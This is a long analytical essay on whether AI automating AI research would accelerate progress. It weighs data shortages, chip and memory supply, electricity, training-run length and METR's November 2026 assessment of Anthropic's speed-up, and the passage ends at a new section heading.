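If 1,000 agents work on coding tasks that take half an hour each, they produce 48,000 graded attempts a day. If they instead work on research projects that take three months each, they produce nothing for three months and then 1,000 results. Doubling the number of agents doubles both figures, but the first research results still take three months. Each research project also gets only one grade for thousands of decisions, so it is hard to tell which decisions were good.

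Many skills also leave few records to learn from. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the internet mostly contains descriptions of tasks and advice about them, without the steps involved in doing them. Training on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. In his example, Claude writes convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. Code is an exception, since the text of a program is the work itself.

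For some tasks, the information doesn't exist until someone acts. For example, a company finds out whether customers want a product by selling it. Reed considers this the most fundamental reason simulation can't replace real use, but also the more speculative part of his case. Other data may exist, but AI companies don't have it. He is fairly confident, for example, that none of them could learn much from its data about which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort.

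His essay is mainly about whether automated AI research would quickly lead to great skill in everything else. AI research is easier to learn from than other work because an AI company can watch it happen on its own computers.

### Whether data would slow a takeoff

The scenario that Transformer examined in July 2026 starts with AI that automates its own development. Within months, this AI makes its own training data and environments, and discovers how to learn as efficiently as people do. It then learns other fields from a small number of real examples.

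Reed told Transformer that the need for training data would slow even the first step. AI research includes designing experiments, coordinating dozens of parallel projects, running huge computing clusters and producing chips, and much of the knowledge this requires is in people's heads. He imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wearing a camera and narrating their work. He thinks developers would need months of such recordings to start, that their first attempt to use them would fail, and that such delays would lengthen a takeoff by several years.

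Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several frontier developers. The company makes tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, meaning attacks that use hidden instructions to take over an agent. Writing these tasks requires people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and he says only a limited number are available to hire. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. Synthetic data might not fill the gap, because a model that doesn't understand a messy real-world setting can't write realistic data about it.

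McIntyre's account is the closest thing to evidence of a current shortage, but he sells the scarce product. Reed's estimate of several years is a guess about a process that nobody has tried. METR foresaw no data shortage at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but its index of progress, as Infobae notes, covers tasks that are easy to verify, and agents can make data most easily for those tasks.

Davidson partly agrees with the sceptics. He thinks a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of data on coding but much less on skills such as research taste. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to build data for most parts of the research process. He expects two further costs once AI does most of the research:

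- **New techniques arrive without a literature.** Models understand the Transformer architecture from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, not from the original paper alone. When AI invents a replacement, nothing of the kind will exist, and agents will have to write a large and varied set of examples themselves.
- **Human expertise stops being a source of better data.** Developers now improve data by filtering out bad examples or paying experts for good ones. An AI that is better than the experts has to work out still better examples from scratch, which uses scarce compute.

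Davidson argues that data problems would lengthen each step of AI progress, but that each step would still be shorter than the last. If three successive generations of AI would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, and data problems add 50% to each, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. He would be surprised if data made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. His argument depends on data problems slowing each generation by about the same proportion. If they instead made the first generation take 1.5 times as long, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, every generation would take 18 months and progress wouldn't accelerate at all. Davidson gives reasons to expect the proportion to stay roughly constant, but no measurements.

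### Learning from fewer examples

The optimists' main answer to the shortage is that automated researchers would find methods that need much less data. Human learning shows that this is possible. Transformer notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's cars needed. Similarly, someone who hears and reads 50,000 words a day takes in about 365 million words in 20 years, while frontier models train on trillions.

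Both comparisons are rough. The teenager has spent years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, and evolution shaped the brain they learn with. Models also absorb far more facts than any person. Models learn faster from examples in a prompt than from training, so they can often follow an invented file format after seeing it a few times. But this ability is weaker over longer periods, as in the Epoch AI test where keeping notes on a board game didn't help.

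It is unclear how fast the gap is closing. Models now need much less compute to reach a given level of ability, but Davidson and Reed think much of the reduction may come from better data rather than better learning methods. Davidson isn't sure that training from scratch will ever match people. He has more confidence in some combination of learning from context, synthetic data and entirely new methods.

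Reed replies that even a perfect learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist. Davidson proposes collecting it. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience of every job. That would be too little for today's models, but more than enough for one that learned as efficiently as a person. Employers might refuse, since their data often protects them from competitors, but Davidson expects many to agree if the resulting AI works only for them.

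Reed also doubts that researchers could recognise a better learning method without testing it on real work. Davidson disagrees, pointing out that learning methods carry over between fields much better than trained models do. For example, the AlphaZero method worked for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. He suggests developing a method on coding and mathematics, then testing it on very different digital tasks, such as *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and government IT systems, along with a few real-world tasks.

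## Chips, electricity and training time

Better learning methods would reduce the data and computing that a model needs, but the model would still run on chips that someone has to make, house and power. Agents can rewrite a company's training code in a day, but training a large model takes months and building a memory-chip factory takes years.

### How fast computing power grows

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown could be a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

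This growth comes from both more chips and better ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that between 2019 and 2025, the number of chips in the leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year, so total performance grew about 2.6 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, rose by 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Their combined computing power doubled to that of 2 million H100s (the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit), so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful.

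The largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If supply grew 2.5-fold a year and the largest run grew fivefold, that run's share of the world's AI computing would be eight times as large after three years. Leading companies can keep taking a larger share for a few more years. After that, according to Epoch AI, they could keep up their pace only if the whole industry built computing capacity faster, and its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

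### Why memory is scarce

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the three main components an AI chip needs for the four leading American chip designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

| Component | What it does | Main makers | When supply was tightest | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Connects logic and memory side by side | TSMC | Late 2024 to early 2025 | 80% to 85% after TSMC expanded |
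| High-bandwidth memory | Stores data and feeds it to the logic quickly | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Since 2025 | Nearly all in late 2025 |
| Advanced logic | Does the calculations | TSMC | Perhaps the next few years | About 11% in 2024 and 2025 |

The shares help explain how the supply of AI chips could double in nine months even though factories take years to build. AI chip designers outbid other customers for capacity that already existed. They can still outbid others for logic capacity, since most of it is used for phones, PCs and networking equipment. They already buy nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, so any more has to come from new production or from lines that make other kinds of memory. TweakTown blames demand from data centres for the shortages and price rises now facing buyers of PCs and phones.

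New chips also use more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than twice as much as its H200. The four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July 2026 that the memory industry was heading for its worst-ever shortage (Yang and Li, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*). He later said he expected it to last through the end of 2030, though he added that nobody knows exactly (Borecraft, *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of 2030*, 2026). The chairman of the parent company, SK Group, had said in March that supply would stay more than 20% short through 2030 because extra wafers take at least four to five years to secure (Digital Watch, *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns*,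 2026).

SK Hynix profits from high memory prices, so it isn't a neutral source for these forecasts. But major customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines, which suggests they expect a long shortage too. In May, Epoch AI expected the bottleneck to last through 2027.

Supply can grow quickly even during a shortage. If demand grows 2.5 times a year and supply always stays 20% below it, supply reaches any given level only about three months after demand does. The delay would be longer for the memory industry as a whole, where demand grows more slowly. A shortage does far more damage if supply growth slows, and SK Hynix's statements don't make clear whether it will. A rich company may also be less affected than the average buyer. METR foresaw no major bottleneck at Anthropic over a 12-month period that includes most of 2027, when Kwak expects the worst shortage.

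### Electricity and buildings

The largest AI data centre by power is now New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with about 946 at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The ranking is uncertain, because Epoch's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. In November, Epoch still called Colossus 2 the largest by computing power. It had projected that Colossus 2 would have the computing power of about 1.1 million H100 chips from July.

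The record for electrical power at an AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. New chips do more computation per watt, so computing power can grow faster than the electricity supply.

Judging by the sites under construction, the power record may grow more slowly from here. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, while the ten-month trend would put the record at about 3,600 megawatts by then. A company could still start a larger site, since the biggest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. At the sites in Epoch AI's earlier data, reaching a full gigawatt has taken or will take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. Companies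 can also spread a training run over several sites, so the size of any one site matters less.

Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that money doesn't seem to be the immediate obstacle. But as of June 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, so further growth in spending would depend more on borrowing, savings or outside investors. American investment in AI computing infrastructure had already doubled from 0.7% of GDP to 1.4%, and three more doublings would take it to about 11%.

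### Waiting for a training run

Suppose each generation of a model takes six months, three for research and three for training. If agents made the research instant, each generation would still take three months, so the pace would only double. This is the limit Amdahl's law gives when half the time can be sped up (p = 0.5). In practice, research continues while the next model trains, but the agents doing it run on the old model until that training ends.

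The limit depends on how much of the time between new models is spent on training. Tom Davidson examined this problem in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). At the time, a frontier training run took about three months, and new frontier models came out one to two years apart. With those figures, progress would have been four to eight times as fast if research had taken no time.

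Training time need not stay fixed either, because better algorithms can shorten training runs, as Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* When training becomes twice as efficient, a company normally uses the gain to train a more capable model in the same time. It could instead train an equally capable model in half the time. The table shows how this affects the six-month cycle.

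| Times that research time has halved | Cycle if training always takes three months | Cycle if training time halves too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 3.75 months | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 3.4 months | 0.75 months |

Shortening training runs uses up efficiency gains that could have made the models more capable. Davidson's median guess is that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To halve the training time as well, the company needs a sixth doubling, which shortens the run without improving the model. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

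If N doublings would otherwise be enough to double the pace of progress, retraining raises the number to N + 1. The delay is small when N is large, but when N is 1, retraining doubles the number required. Long training runs therefore matter most in the scenarios where progress would otherwise accelerate fastest.

The calculation assumes that companies can finish training sooner by dividing it among enough chips, which may not be possible because the updates have to happen in sequence. An algorithm that reduces the computation needed for each update saves time only if the chips can also complete the update faster. Davidson says if they can't, retraining could slow progress much more.

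So far, companies have mostly made their training runs longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training. Without it, training compute would grow about threefold a year instead of fivefold. Epoch thinks the trend could end around 2027, because a very long run ties a company to the chips and algorithms it had at the start.

A simple calculation shows why faster progress would favour shorter runs. Suppose a run has to finish by a certain date, and that waiting a year to start would let the company train G times as efficiently. A run of d years then achieves an amount of training proportional to

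d × G^(−d)

The best length for a training run is 1/ln G years, where G is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, the best length is about nine months. If progress becomes ten times faster, it falls to about 26 days, because a longer run would lose more from starting with old methods than it gained from the extra time. Companies would then have a reason to shorten their runs before anything forced them to.

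Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model of what happens if training runs have not become shorter by the time AI automates all AI research. In the model, software improves about ten times faster than it did in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite. Real systems would reach some physical limit first, so the differences between columns are more informative than the number of months in any one column.

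| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining now makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Some of that delay comes from having less compute for research rather than from waiting, because the version with retraining spends half its compute on training while the other version spends all of it on research. Davidson calls the work a rough research note and is less confident in it than in his other work, but it shows that retraining matters much more if automation arrives suddenly than if companies have years to shorten their training runs.

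Many improvements don't require a new model. A better harness or a faster way of running a model can help as soon as it is ready, and fine-tuning takes far less time than training from scratch. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after training were equivalent to tripling training compute each year, about the same gain as from better training algorithms. If that is still roughly true, a large part of software progress doesn't have to wait for the next long training run.

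### Robots, cells and patients

Developing some AI capabilities requires evidence from outside a computer. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, even if an agent designs the drug in an afternoon. An experiment that follows cells through 30 divisions takes a month if they divide once a day. A robot that needs a minute to pack a box can make at most 1,440 attempts a day.

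Extra equipment helps with some of these delays. A thousand robots could make 1.44 million attempts a day. But a five-year trial takes five years whether it has a hundred patients or a thousand, although more patients make the result more precise. To save time, researchers have to replace the slow measurement with a faster one, such as a blood test that predicts survival or a simulation of the robot. Someone then has to check the substitute against the slow measurement at least once.

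These delays would hold back AI's usefulness in medicine or manufacturing more than its progress in coding or mathematics, where trials run on computers. Chip production is an exception because it supplies AI research but depends on factories and physical tests.

### What agents can do about the limits

Agents can get more out of existing chips almost immediately. They can write faster kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations, and find ways to run finished models with less computing. If a company halves the computing that each agent needs, it can run 60,000 agents where it ran 30,000, without waiting for new chips. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing to make companies work harder on efficiency.

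The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Much of the drop comes from smaller models matching older, larger ones, so a company can run many more agents of last year's quality but adds fewer of the best current quality. Faster kernels can't deliver gains this large for long, because every chip has a maximum speed.

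Agents could also help design better chips. Past hardware research has been very productive. In an earlier report that Eth and Davidson cite, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022 halved the cost of computing about five times. They warn that this estimate may be too high, because factories also became cheaper to run as they grew and their operators gained experience. Much of the research spending also went to expensive experiments, which agents can't replace merely by thinking faster.

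A better chip design has no effect until factories make it, but it can then spread quickly because most of AI companies' computing capacity is new. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold each year and nobody retires a chip, 60% of all capacity is less than a year old. Suppose agents design a chip that does twice as much with the same materials, and every factory switches to it at once. A year later, total capacity would be 1.6 times what it would have been with the old design. In practice, the switch takes time. Nvidia recently began shipping its Rubin chips, but had recorded no sales of them by the end of its July quarter.

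Making more chips is the hardest part to speed up. Agents may help engineers plan a factory or find faults in production, but SK Group estimates that the extra wafers are still four to five years away. Over the next few years, a design that needs less memory could therefore be worth more than one that only calculates faster.

Chips' ability to run agents can improve faster than their raw speed. Jason Li of Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. His measure includes memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal when an agent has to process a long history. If Anthropic kept a constant share of that capacity and ran models of the same size, it could go from 30,000 agents to 300,000 in about 18 months. If capacity grew only as fast as raw computing, the same increase would take about 29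 months.

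## How much AI has sped up AI development so far

Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up despite slow chip factories and long training runs. METR published its evidence for this on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the METR staff who worked on it think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. They are unsure about both conclusions and wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

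### METR's access to Anthropic

The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR, Anthropic shared figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed employees. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

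METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models and tokens for its research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published text.

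### What the benchmark scores show

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. A model can start helping with research on that day, which may be long before the public hears of it, and some models are never released to the public. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October.

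Since October 2025, scores have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's chart, puts the recent rate at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. At those rates, Anthropic gained about as many points in the last year as in the two years before it.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index also has to place easy and hard tasks on one scale, and the scores don't fully determine the distances between them. If the hardest tasks are placed higher, the models that can do them move up too, and recent progress looks faster. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of them about equally consistent with the data. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly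 any acceleration, so METR's wider conclusion of "about twice" depends on more than the index.

The earlier rate is uncertain too. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. If its normal rate were 20 points a year, 29 points a year would be only 1.45 times normal.

Scores may instead have jumped once, when Anthropic developed the Mythos models, and otherwise kept climbing as before. Zvi thinks the public models alone could support this reading but the unreleased ones rule it out. A smaller jump combined with a faster climb is harder to rule out. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted quite well. A jump of 4 points followed by a climb of 25 points a year gives the same total after one year as a climb of 29 points a year with no jump. After two years the totals are 54 and 58, a small difference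 for such noisy scores.

Some of the unreleased models' scores may also not be independent evidence of a new trend. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and dprkay infers that they are different versions of the same pretrained models as those public ones.

### Tasks that are easy to check

The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. That would be unsurprising, because automated research works best when it has a quick, reliable score to improve. An AI company could get much better at raising such scores without its models improving any faster at choosing research projects.

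The index could also understate progress. METR says the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. It also saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks give too favourable a picture. He uses OpenAI's records of its own internal work, which show the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that agents can complete at least 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, the length of those tasks grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's benchmark results had predicted. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because benchmark tasks have to be graded mechanically.

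His evidence and METR's can both be right. They cover different tasks, and also different companies, because Anthropic hasn't released comparably detailed data on its agents' everyday work. METR's evaluations of public models don't settle the matter either. As the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) puts it, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

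### Why METR thinks AI caused most of the increase

METR's best guess, which is subjective and very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress as of October 2026. If the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2).

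METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why scores began climbing faster after October 2025. Training compute was already growing before then, and continued growth at the same rate would not make scores climb faster. Suppose, as a simplification, that scores rise by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, it would have to grow 25-fold a year to double the rate at which scores rise through compute alone. METR had the company's compute figures, and a change that large would be hard to miss in them.

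METR hadn't expected a large acceleration. Further gains get harder, and progress depends heavily on growth in compute, so doubling the pace would probably take a remarkable increase in some other input, such as AI assistance. Interviews and surveys also suggested that using AI roughly doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

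That mechanism is plausible, but the people closest to the work disagree about how much AI matters. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

### A speed-up that OpenAI had earlier

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the change in late 2025. In an entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written after METR's report, he splits the frontier trend by company. The best score on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, mostly because of OpenAI. The scores of Anthropic's models didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025.

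OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about the same factor. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's 2024 speed-up, because agents weren't very good yet. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later speed-up shouldn't have the same cause.

If he is right, the doubling of Anthropic's pace could also mean a much smaller speedup for AI as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's scores rose 7 points a year until 2024 and 14 after that, while Anthropic's rose 8 points a year until late 2025 and 16 after that. Once Anthropic catches up, the industry's best score rises 16 points a year instead of 14, which is only about a seventh faster.

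Totals can also overstate acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd shows that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of about 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises, even if neither company's growth speeds up. Todd also considers whether Mythos's high scores were a fluke or came from a one-off increase in compute, better agentic skills or a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

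The delayed-training explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 reasonably well, but not its view of October 2026. If new training methods made the climb steeper and AI now accounts for 80% of the extra pace, then either the effect of those methods has faded or the pace has risen further since. METR sees signs that some growth rates have recently increased, which point to further acceleration, but the index scores are too noisy to show it clearly. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would help, because OpenAI also uses coding agents heavily and should be showing its own second speed-up if they are the main cause.

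### Tadepalli's objection

On 28 November, the economist Karthik Tadepalli objected that if Anthropic's research compute grew alongside the uplift from AI, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can use more compute for experiments without changing how it trains its final models.

The result depends on how much each input affects the pace of research and how fast each one grew. The table is based on Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of research is labour^0.6 × compute^0.4, and on the assumption that AI doubled the labour input. Because the contributions multiply, the shares are calculated from their logarithms.

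| Growth in research compute | Effect of AI labour | Effect of compute | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.52 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 100% |
| 2 times | 1.52 | 1.32 | 2.00 | 60% |
| 4 times | 1.52 | 1.74 | 2.64 | 43% |

AI's share drops below half once research compute has grown about 2.8-fold, or less if compute counts for more than it does in Greenblatt's formula. Hiring would reduce AI's share further, since new employees also add to the labour input.

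But research compute was also growing before October 2025, when the pace of progress was steady. If ideas get harder to find, some of that growth only keeps progress from slowing down. Only unusually fast growth in research compute should then count as a cause of the acceleration, and if fourfold growth were normal, we could learn little from the last row about what changed. So the objection is strong if Anthropic's research compute began growing faster around the time its scores did, and much weaker otherwise. Anthropic has not published the figures that would show whether it did.

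### Evidence the public can't see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR quotes the company as saying this was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR provides a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and admits that because of the redactions, readers have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

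Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up research and that it is hard to determine by how much. He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

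Zvi takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the public evidence does. That may be true, since METR's staff saw all the evidence and reached a conclusion most of them had not expected. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team still disagreed after examining it. The full evidence probably favours a real acceleration without settling its size or cause.

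The redactions matter particularly for METR's tentative finding that limits on algorithms, compute or data would not prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Even if that finding is right, a scarce input could still slow progress considerably.

### Why staff estimates are so much higher

In informal Slack polls in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Brinsa says employees answered the polls with emoji reactions.

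METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and individual productivity is not the same as the pace of a whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its May review of the company's February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions had framing problems. Anthropic's summary also counted a missing response as a negative one. Earlier METR research found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

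The meaning of "12 times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research suggests a demanding test for the earlier claim of 4 times. A company with a true fourfold gain would value its AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI. That speedup would have to cover meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. For the claim of 12 times, the comparison would be with employees working 12 times as fast.

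Greenblatt's formula implies that a true 12-fold gain would make research about 4.4 times as fast on the same compute. METR's estimates imply that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would require only about a 2.4-fold gain under the same formula.

People can truthfully report a speedup much larger than their overall gain from AI. Suppose someone uses AI to finish an analysis in one day that would have taken 12 days by hand. AI made that job 12 times faster, but without it, they might have skipped the analysis and spent the day on something nearly as useful. A fair estimate of the gain compares the value of the analysis with the value of what they would have done that day without AI.

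Another way to estimate the gain is to look at how much code staff write. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a post for METR, Thomas Kwa calculates that, under several standard economic models, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

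In a simple version of such a calculation, if code counts for a third of a researcher's output and everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or 2 times the output. If code counts for half, it gives 2.8 times. Both figures are close to the 2.4 implied by METR's later estimates. But Kwa assumes each line is as good and concise as it was before 2025. That assumption could make a large difference, because on GitHub a 17-fold increase in lines of code came with only a 1.3-fold increase in releases.

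### The figures Anthropic published

Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up rose during 2026, though they don't all measure the same thing.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Mythos system card | Well short of 2 times overall |
| August risk report, public version | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August risk report, private version | Just below 2 times |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times |
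| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR, November | 1.9 times on the AECI |

The last three figures don't show that progress sped up again within weeks. The Opus figure is a minimum, and according to Infobae, METR says its estimate is higher than the Haiku estimate because it includes newer, unreleased models.

The public and private August versions differ mainly in tone. In the private version, Anthropic thought its speedup estimate of just under 2 was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the company had exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

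The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches thresholds to how much AI speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi, goes further. Based on the November assessment and the policy, it looks to her as though Anthropic has already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

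Other forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. According to Zvi, Greenblatt predicted one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and several people have since moved their forecasts of full automation earlier.

### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the R&D work AI does, not how fast models improve. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads" the task.

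Mint reports that Anthropic rated its work from internal records such as Slack messages. In August 2026, 26% of its AI research and development was at AL4, and more than 90% was at AL3 or higher. None of the work it measured was at AL5. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic thinks any frontier developer could produce the same kind of figures from its own data and have a third party validate them, though so far the ratings are Anthropic's own.

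The share of work led by AI can rise without people handing over any work they used to do. Suppose researchers complete 100 tasks a month, then have Claude do 35 more clean-up jobs that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although people still do all the original work. Anthropic staff use Claude for such jobs, but nobody has published how much of the 26% they make up. The index is more useful for tracking how automation spreads within one company than for estimating its effect on progress.

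In an early September update on its attempt to automate research, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", Ghaffary reported. OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, people also had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

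If a person has to step in on half of a company's longer tasks, the number of tasks the company can run at once depends on how many people are available to supervise them. A system that needs help once during a long task can still save most of a researcher's time on it, but the researcher can only run a thousand such tasks at once if they can be available for all of them.

### Assistants and independent agents

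Anthropic's employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously. According to McCandlish, METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. The doubled pace is therefore mostly evidence about what skilled researchers can do with good AI assistants, and much weaker evidence about what more agents would add.

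These gains shrink once researchers have as many agents as they can direct well. Suppose 1,000 researchers can each direct 30 agents well, for a total of 30,000. To use 300,000, each researcher would have to direct 300. Unless the agents needed much less attention, many would wait for instructions or do work that nobody had time to check. For example, a researcher who used to skip experiments because they took two days to set up gains a lot from the first agent that can set them up, but little from the hundredth.

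Anthropic also adopted better models and hired people in the year its pace doubled, so the published data can't show how much of the gain came from having more agents.

Autonomous work may soon matter more. METR saw signs of this, and Brinsa reports that employees described early examples in some parts of model training. If agents become able to choose, run and check experiments with little help, the number of researchers available to direct them would limit the gains less, but the computing power available for experiments would still limit the gains.

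## Whether faster progress would keep accelerating

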